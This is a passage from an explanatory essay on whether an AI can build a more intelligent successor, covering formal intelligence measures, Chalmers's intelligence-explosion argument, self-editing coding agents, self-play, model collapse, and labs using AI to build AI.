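Leike and Hutter proved that for every program there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible, even if the program does nothing. They also constructed a machine on which the original AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. This machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever.

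For agents with a fixed, finite lifetime, there is even a machine on which all agents get the same score. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so nothing the agent does affects its expected reward. A child therefore could not score higher or lower than its parent on that machine.

Requiring a child to do at least as well as its parent in every environment, and better in some, does not avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter show that no agent ever passes this test against another. If a child and its parent would act differently after the same history, there is an environment that produces that history and then rewards only the parent's choice.

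When a program uses the same weights to predict a computable sequence of bits, a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the data eventually correct the predictions. But an agent that chooses its own actions can avoid the data that would correct it. If AIXI's weights imply that leaving a routine will almost certainly lead to zero reward forever, AIXI will stick to the routine as long as it gives reasonably high reward, and will never find out that the danger isn't real.

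Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can depend on the machine. They suggested using only simple reference machines and expected the choice among them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines can simulate each other, and found that his equations had no solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines whose programs can be translated to and from those of a standard machine with little overhead, but this requires choosing the standard machine.

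Parent and child can still be meaningfully compared despite these results. If the child is better at copying letters, alphabets and noughts and crosses, that remains true on every machine. But whether it is more intelligent overall depends on the choice of weights.

### Hibbard's ladder

Hibbard (2011) made two other criticisms of universal intelligence in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*. The measure gives most of the credit for simple environments, whereas we usually judge people by how they handle difficult ones. It also starts counting rewards in the first round, before the agent has had time to learn.

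His alternative is a guessing game. In each round, an evader picks 0 or 1 while a predictor tries to guess the choice. Both can see all the earlier rounds. The predictor passes if it is always right from some round onwards, even if it made mistakes before then.

Hibbard sorts the evaders into levels by how much computing time they may use. Each level allows at least as much time as the one below it. A program can calculate these time limits using only ordinary arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every evader.

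For any computable time limit, there is a predictor that passes against every evader that runs within that limit. In round *n*, this predictor runs all programs of length up to *n* for the permitted time and bases its guess on the results. A parent that knows this method could build a child at any level without outside help, regardless of its own level, so there is also no general barrier to building a better child under Hibbard's measure.

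No predictor with a time limit of Hibbard's kind can reach every rung, because an evader with enough extra time can simulate the predictor and choose the opposite of its guess. But a predictor's limit can grow faster than all of Hibbard's. For example, in round *n* it might use rung *n*'s limit. From round 5 onwards, its limit is then at least as large as rung 5's, and the same holds for every other rung. The predictor built for this limit succeeds on every rung.

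This is why Alexander objects that many agents can climb the whole ladder. Predictors with even faster-growing limits can climb it too, so the measure cannot rank them. If a parent and its child were both predictors of this type, we could not use the measure to determine which was better.

The objection is weaker for real machines, which have finite memory. Hibbard also defines a version of his measure for them, in which each rung is a set of evaders with a limited number of internal states. Every such machine has a highest rung it can reach, and its score includes how many rounds it takes to get there.

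Alexander suggested using ordinals to extend the original hierarchy past its finite levels. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, later separated two parts of Hibbard's proposal. The first measures a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it defeats can grow, and the second converts growth rates into whole numbers. They call Hibbard's method of conversion somewhat arbitrary and describe several replacements, some of which use number systems that contain infinite numbers.

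### Ordinals or real numbers?

Alexander also objects to measuring intelligence with real numbers. His master agent designs an endless series of sub-agents, each much more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master agent. Such an agent is possible if intelligence is measured in ordinals, but not if it is measured in whole numbers. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) proves that it is also impossible with real numbers if "much more intelligent" always means a gain of at least some fixed amount.

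Suppose the fixed amount is 0.01 and the first sub-agent scores 0. After *n* further designs, the latest sub-agent scores at least *n*/100. If the master's score is 50, some sub-agent passes it within about 5,000 designs. With a smaller fixed amount, this still happens but may take more designs.

The relationship between the master and its sub-agents appears in some well-understood cases, such as the running times of programs. On an input of length *n*, the running times of a series of programs might grow like *n*, *n*², *n*³ and so on. Each program becomes far slower than the one before as inputs get longer, but a program whose running time grows like 2^*n* eventually becomes slower than any of them. The lineage that adds consistency statements is another example, because it continues past all its finite generations.

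If intelligence is like this, a scale from 0 to 1 must give misleadingly small differences between some agents. The shrinking gains in an endless lineage would then be an artifact of the scale. Legg and Hutter had joked that critics who called their work obviously flawed could never name a concrete flaw. Alexander suggests that this distortion may be one. He considers it plausible that intelligence has this structure, but offers no proof.

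The same difficulty affects the rewards that universal intelligence adds up. In one of Alexander's examples, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives ω on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, doubling each time, and nothing in between. A patient agent should keep pressing blue, because no finite number of 1s adds up to ω. If we replace ω with a million so that the rewards are ordinary numbers, the agent will eventually have to press blue more than a million times for the next reward, and pressing red that many times would give more.

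Real numbers can still put the master and its sub-agents in the right order if we give the sub-agents scores of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the master a score of 1. Real numbers can preserve the order of any ranking of programs, because we can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but they cannot also preserve the size of the gaps. We need only the order to decide whether a child is better than its parent, so Alexander's argument against real numbers matters more for how far a lineage can go than for whether a single child can outrank its parent.

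The choice between the two scales also affects lineages that get worse. Alexander's theorem rules out an endless chain of endorsed descendants because a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, as a sequence of real numbers can. In the game that pays 2^(−*k*) in round *k* for changing actions, an agent that wastes the first *n* rounds and then plays perfectly earns 2^(−*n*). Each such agent could print one that wastes an additional round and earns half as much, and the line could continue forever.

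## What the results imply for recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. His argument doesn't require the machine to work alone or to prove anything about its successors, so the formal results apply to it less directly than they seem to.

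### The argument in steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. In simplified form, they are:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. A machine that is significantly more intelligent than its maker can build one significantly more intelligent than any its maker could build.
3. Enough steps of this kind lead to superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

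The argument also assumes that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision not to continue.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly with evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. He expects people to build human-level intelligence eventually, then surpass it by improving the method they used. Not every method can be improved this way. Having children already produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it reliably produce geniuses. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are easier to improve.

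The second premise keeps the process going. Machine 1 is the first machine that is more intelligent than its maker, and machine 0 is that maker, which may be a person. By the second premise, machine 1 can build something significantly more intelligent than anything machine 0 can build. Machine 0 built machine 1, so machine 1 can build a machine 2 that is more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to machine 2, and so on.

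This premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggests that it might fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if the gains diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original maker. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original. Every machine in both lineages builds a better one, but only the first lineage leads to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats Good's argument as a question about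 the returns from reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence.

Chalmers also points out that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. His premises must therefore use a measure close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Another condition is that the outside help must stay the same. The people who build machine 1 have libraries, laboratories, computers and colleagues, so we can't infer from their success what machine 1 could build in a sealed computer. Good's argument is most plausible for a machine that takes over the designers' work and keeps their resources.

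### Speed and intelligence

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources. The argument for a speed explosion, which he traces to Ray Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. If machines with human-level ability take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only four years. Hutter and Chalmers agree that physics would prevent infinite speed, but today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the change could still be enormous.

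Chalmers combines the two ideas by supposing that each doubling of speed comes with a 10% gain in intelligence. The tenth generation would arrive about a day and a half before the four years were up. By then the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, so most of the early change is in speed.

Hutter also suggests that a speed explosion might happen without anyone observing an explosion of intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If the minds and their world all sped up together, the minds would notice nothing unusual. People outside would see the activity accelerate until they could no longer follow it. Eventually it might look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information has no visible pattern.

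A speed explosion also depends on the physical world. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, factories turn a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers. In an outward explosion, they turn increasing amounts of matter into computers of the same efficiency. The software can design the computers, but something outside it has to build them. If we count computing time as outside help, the parent has outside help in both cases.

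None of this affects an agent's level in Alexander's measure, which ignores speed.

### Which premises the formal results affect

The lineage that adds consistency statements improves forever without using the second premise. Every parent applies the same rule, and later provers are no better at designing provers than the first. By Beklemishev's measure, each generation after Peano arithmetic adds the same amount. A lone parent can therefore start an endless series of improvements, but this one isn't an explosion because it doesn't accelerate.

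A closed deterministic lineage can gain only a few bits of descriptive complexity over a million generations. This bound would rule out an intelligence explosion if intelligence were the same as complexity. But a short program can have great ability if it has enough time to run, so the bound doesn't affect Good's argument.

Bounded measures such as universal intelligence affect the third premise, because gains on them must eventually shrink. This matters only if the limit is close. Chalmers finds it implausible that human intelligence is at or near the maximum, and a person and the best possible agent could differ vastly in ability even if both score below 1.

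The theorems about gates concern selection. A parent that cannot recognise every improvement can still build the ones it does recognise, so the limits these theorems prove might slow an intelligence explosion but do not prevent one.

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine more intelligent than its maker. Alexander's theorem implies that no parent can totally endorse such a machine, if we measure intelligence by ordinal level. The proportionality thesis may still be true of endorsed children. For example, a parent at level ω² may be able to endorse a child at level ω·1000, which is more intelligent than any child that a parent at level ω·2 could endorse. But every endorsed child is still less intelligent than its own parent, so no explosion starts.

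### Alexander's case against an explosion

Alexander drew two conclusions from the theorem in 2019. First, a designer that knows its machine's code and truthfulness cannot design even one machine more intelligent than itself, so an intelligence explosion cannot begin. Second, machines cannot go on designing machines in this way forever, because there is no infinite chain of total endorsement. The second conclusion does not depend on his measure of intelligence or any other.

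His statements about how much this proves vary. In one place he says the result seems to disprove an explosion or severely limit it, and in another he says only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion" of sufficiently advanced AI. By 2020 Alexander was more cautious, writing that the results might suggest scepticism "at first glance" but immediately pointing to the loophole of two secretive parents.

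The second conclusion applies only to infinite chains, but an intelligence explosion can happen in a finite number of generations. In the example with 10% gains, 49 generations were enough to multiply intelligence by 100. Chalmers anticipated this kind of restriction, noting that the proportionality thesis need only hold for a limited number of generations, such as the first 100. Alexander's theorem allows finite chains far longer than that.

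The first conclusion depends on how intelligence is measured. Good was interested in machines that design better machines, and ordinal level may have little to do with that ability. Chalmers shows how to state the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs one ability, perhaps programming, that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. It also needs a second ability that we care about, perhaps scientific reasoning, that increases along with the first.

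In his later reply to commentators, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation creates a more intelligent one. This definition doesn't require a parent to know that its child is truthful, so an explosion could happen even if parents couldn't know this about their more intelligent children. Each generation could also take in new information, in which case the parents would have outside help.

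Even a machine that requires total endorsement might take part in an explosion of practical ability, since that ability can rise while ordinal levels fall. Alexander's theorem would be strong evidence against an explosion only if we had reason to think that falling levels eventually reduce the ability to design machines, and he gives none.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Current systems usually rely on tests instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that supplies the model's instructions and tools. An agent can change this software, but the language model stays fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

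The process keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent at random from the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer working children have a better chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and it goes on to more if it does well enough.
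5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to edit files more precisely and to make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. The best agent also outscored the original, 59.5% to 19%, when the team switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

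The experiment also provides some evidence for the proportionality thesis. In one comparison, only the original agent made changes, and the scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that better coding agents are also better at improving coding agents, at least for a while.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this link more directly and found it weak. The paper measured how closely the ratings that different methods gave an agent correlated with the eventual performance of its best descendant. The Darwin Gödel Machine rates an agent by its own test results, and the correlation for these ratings was 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations may be low partly because agents created late in a run have little time to produce good descendants. Still, the result fits Chalmers's worry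 that greater ability might not make a system a much better designer.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent together with all its descendants, dividing the number of tests they have passed by the number they have taken. Suppose agent A passed 6 of its 10 tests and its two children passed 3 of 10 each. Their combined score is 12/30, or 40%. Agent B passed only 4 of 10, but its two children passed 7 of 10 and 6 of 10, so their combined score is 17/30, or about 57%. The machine is then more likely to create the next child from B, although A did better on its own tests. The combined score had a correlation with the best descendant's performance of 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot.

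The gain in the final scores was smaller. On the 60 tasks, the new method improved from 40% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks, though it used less than half the computing time. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The best agent also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that it had not seen, so its gains were not limited to one set of tests.

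Wang and colleagues proved that a machine with access to the true value of every family could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But the proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that tests can be repeated without affecting each other, and that only the final agent matters. A real Gödel machine runs only once, and its thinking uses up some of its time.

Both systems get a lot of outside help. People wrote the software problems and the tests that judge the answers, and other companies trained the language models on human text. The agents also cannot change the procedure that keeps the archive and selects parents. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, classify nearly all current self-improving systems as weak, because these systems improve performance within a fixed method. In their view, no deployed system has convincingly shown the strong form,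 in which a system improves its own ability to improve.

Newer systems make this distinction somewhat less clear. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a software problem. But the problem and the program it must repair still come from outside.

### Self-play without human data

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that trains on problems it sets itself. For example, the model writes a short program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to find the output. The model then tries to predict that output and learns from whether its prediction was right. Comparable models trained on human-made problems, and one of them used 457,000 in mathematics and 27,000 in coding. The Absolute Zero models used no human-made problems in this stage of training, but they started from Qwen2.5 models that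 had already learned from large amounts of existing text.

The outside help here is the code executor, which serves the same purpose as the rules of chess in AlphaZero. It always returns the right answer, even when the model misunderstands the program. There is also always another program to run, whereas a coding agent that solved all 500 tasks in SWE-bench would learn nothing more from its score on that benchmark.

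Of the systems described here, this one comes nearest to a lone parent. An executor is a program, so someone could put it in a sealed computer with the starting model and the training code. The parent would then contain everything it needed except computing time. It would have received the human text before it began making the child. Alexander's theorem still wouldn't apply, because language models produce many false statements and the parent couldn't know that the child was truthful.

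A sealed computer of this kind has a narrower limit, which is that self-play inside it gives the child no new facts about the world. An executor can show what a program prints, but not whether a medicine works or a bridge will stand. Self-play could still make the child much better at reasoning about code, and perhaps at mathematics.

### Training on a model's own output

Without a test, a model that trains on its own output may get worse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, and concluded that careless training on generated material causes "irreversible defects". According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data disappear, and the model's behaviour becomes much narrower.

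Suppose, for example, that each model exactly copies the word frequencies in its training data, and that a rare word makes up one in every 1,000 words of one model's output. If the next model trains on a random sample of 1,000 words from that output, the chance that the rare word is missing is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, neither the next model nor any later one will produce it. A larger sample delays the loss, but over enough generations some sample will miss the word.

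*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts a lower limit on the damage for data that follow a bell curve, when every generation trains only on the last one's output. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected error after *T* generations is at least

1 − e^(−*cT*²),

where *c* is smaller for larger samples. If *c* is 0.0001, the minimum is about 1% after 10 generations and 63% after 100. Larger samples postpone the collapse, but keeping some of the original data changes the outcome, even if it makes up only 1% of the total.

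Real data can prevent errors from growing without limit over many generations, but models may still stop improving. *Context Collapse* also describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further as its training set grows. Stability is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, which requires models to keep improving.

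*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and recommends adding enough fresh real data in every cycle. Another remedy is to check the model's answers and discard the wrong ones. If a model gets a certain type of problem right 30% of the time and makes ten independent attempts, there is about a 97% chance that at least one correct answer will remain. A successor trained on the remaining answers may do better than 30%. But if the model never finds a correct answer, checking leaves no examples for the successor to train on.

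The result depends on how good the verifier is. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that a perfect outside verifier could keep repeated training stable, but one that has seen only a narrow range of data will select examples that resemble that data. The model's output then becomes narrower even though every example passed the check. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists several remedies of this kind and observes that they all assume the developers control the training loop, know which model generated the data, or have correct labels.

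Researchers are still working out how much checking can achieve without fresh data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this question for linear regression, one of the simplest forms of prediction. It also cites several earlier experiments in which models improved by training on their own output under suitable conditions.

Model collapse happens because each model is trained on only a sample of what its predecessor can produce, so it doesn't apply to every machine that builds a successor. An AI working alone doesn't have to train its successor that way. It can copy its own file without losing anything, and it may gain something by working out new consequences of the information it already has.

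### AI in AI research

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems at Google DeepMind help researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and fix errors. The company released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between 13 October and 18 November 2026.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, said in a November interview that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's recent gains and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). He did not claim that the process runs by itself.

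Faster releases alone do not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. If AI saved researchers the same amount of work on every new model, progress would be faster than before but would not keep accelerating.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which is speeding up its work. It uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, made a similar distinction in August, according to Bao Yilong's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. He said current technology was far from independently redesigning a whole model, and compared using AI to design parts of other AI systems to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines.

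Sekhon still expects recursive self-improvement within the next few years. Bao adds that Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who spoke at the same conference, said it might come in 2027 or 2028.

These forecasts are about companies with people, data and enormous computing resources, so theorems about an AI that builds a successor without outside help don't contradict them. Sekhon described recursive self-improvement as the central reason for the industry's investment. According to Bao, Google alone is spending about $200 billion in 2026 on AI data centres and related equipment.

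A new model at an AI company does not have a lone parent in the formal sense. It comes from many older models, thousands of employees and a large amount of data, and its makers judge it by tests that they did not derive from the older models' code. Even a fully automated company with no human designers would have outside help if it kept collecting data, running experiments and buying computers.

### Waiting for experiments

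Needing outside help can also limit the speed of an explosion, because the machines may have to wait for it. Even automated researchers, for example, have to wait for physical results. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a summary of a Google DeepMind report, describes how progress from recursive improvement might keep accelerating or might level off when experiments and hardware production can't keep up.

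Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much intelligence can help. In his model, a researcher chooses one hypothesis at a time to test, and every test takes the same time. A fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful. With probability *β*, which represents intelligence, the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a test is useful is therefore

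*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Suppose one in ten hypotheses is useful. A researcher with *β* = 0.9 makes a useful choice 91% of the time, and one with *β* = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it. Even a researcher that chooses perfectly has to run the tests. In Luuk's simulations, such a researcher needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

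The limit depends on the weaker researcher, so it can still allow a large speedup. In the simulations, the more intelligent researcher was up to 82 times as fast as one that chose almost at random. The model also leaves out some ways intelligence helps. A clever researcher might design tests that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. Ten such tests can find the one right answer among 1,024, while checking the hypotheses one by one would take about 500 tests on average. A company could also run many copies of a researcher and many experiments in parallel.

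Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, where tests can be very fast. Much of AI research is digital, but training a large model can take weeks, and building a data centre or a chip factory takes longer. A successor that needs such a training run cannot be ready until the run ends, however quickly its parent designed it.
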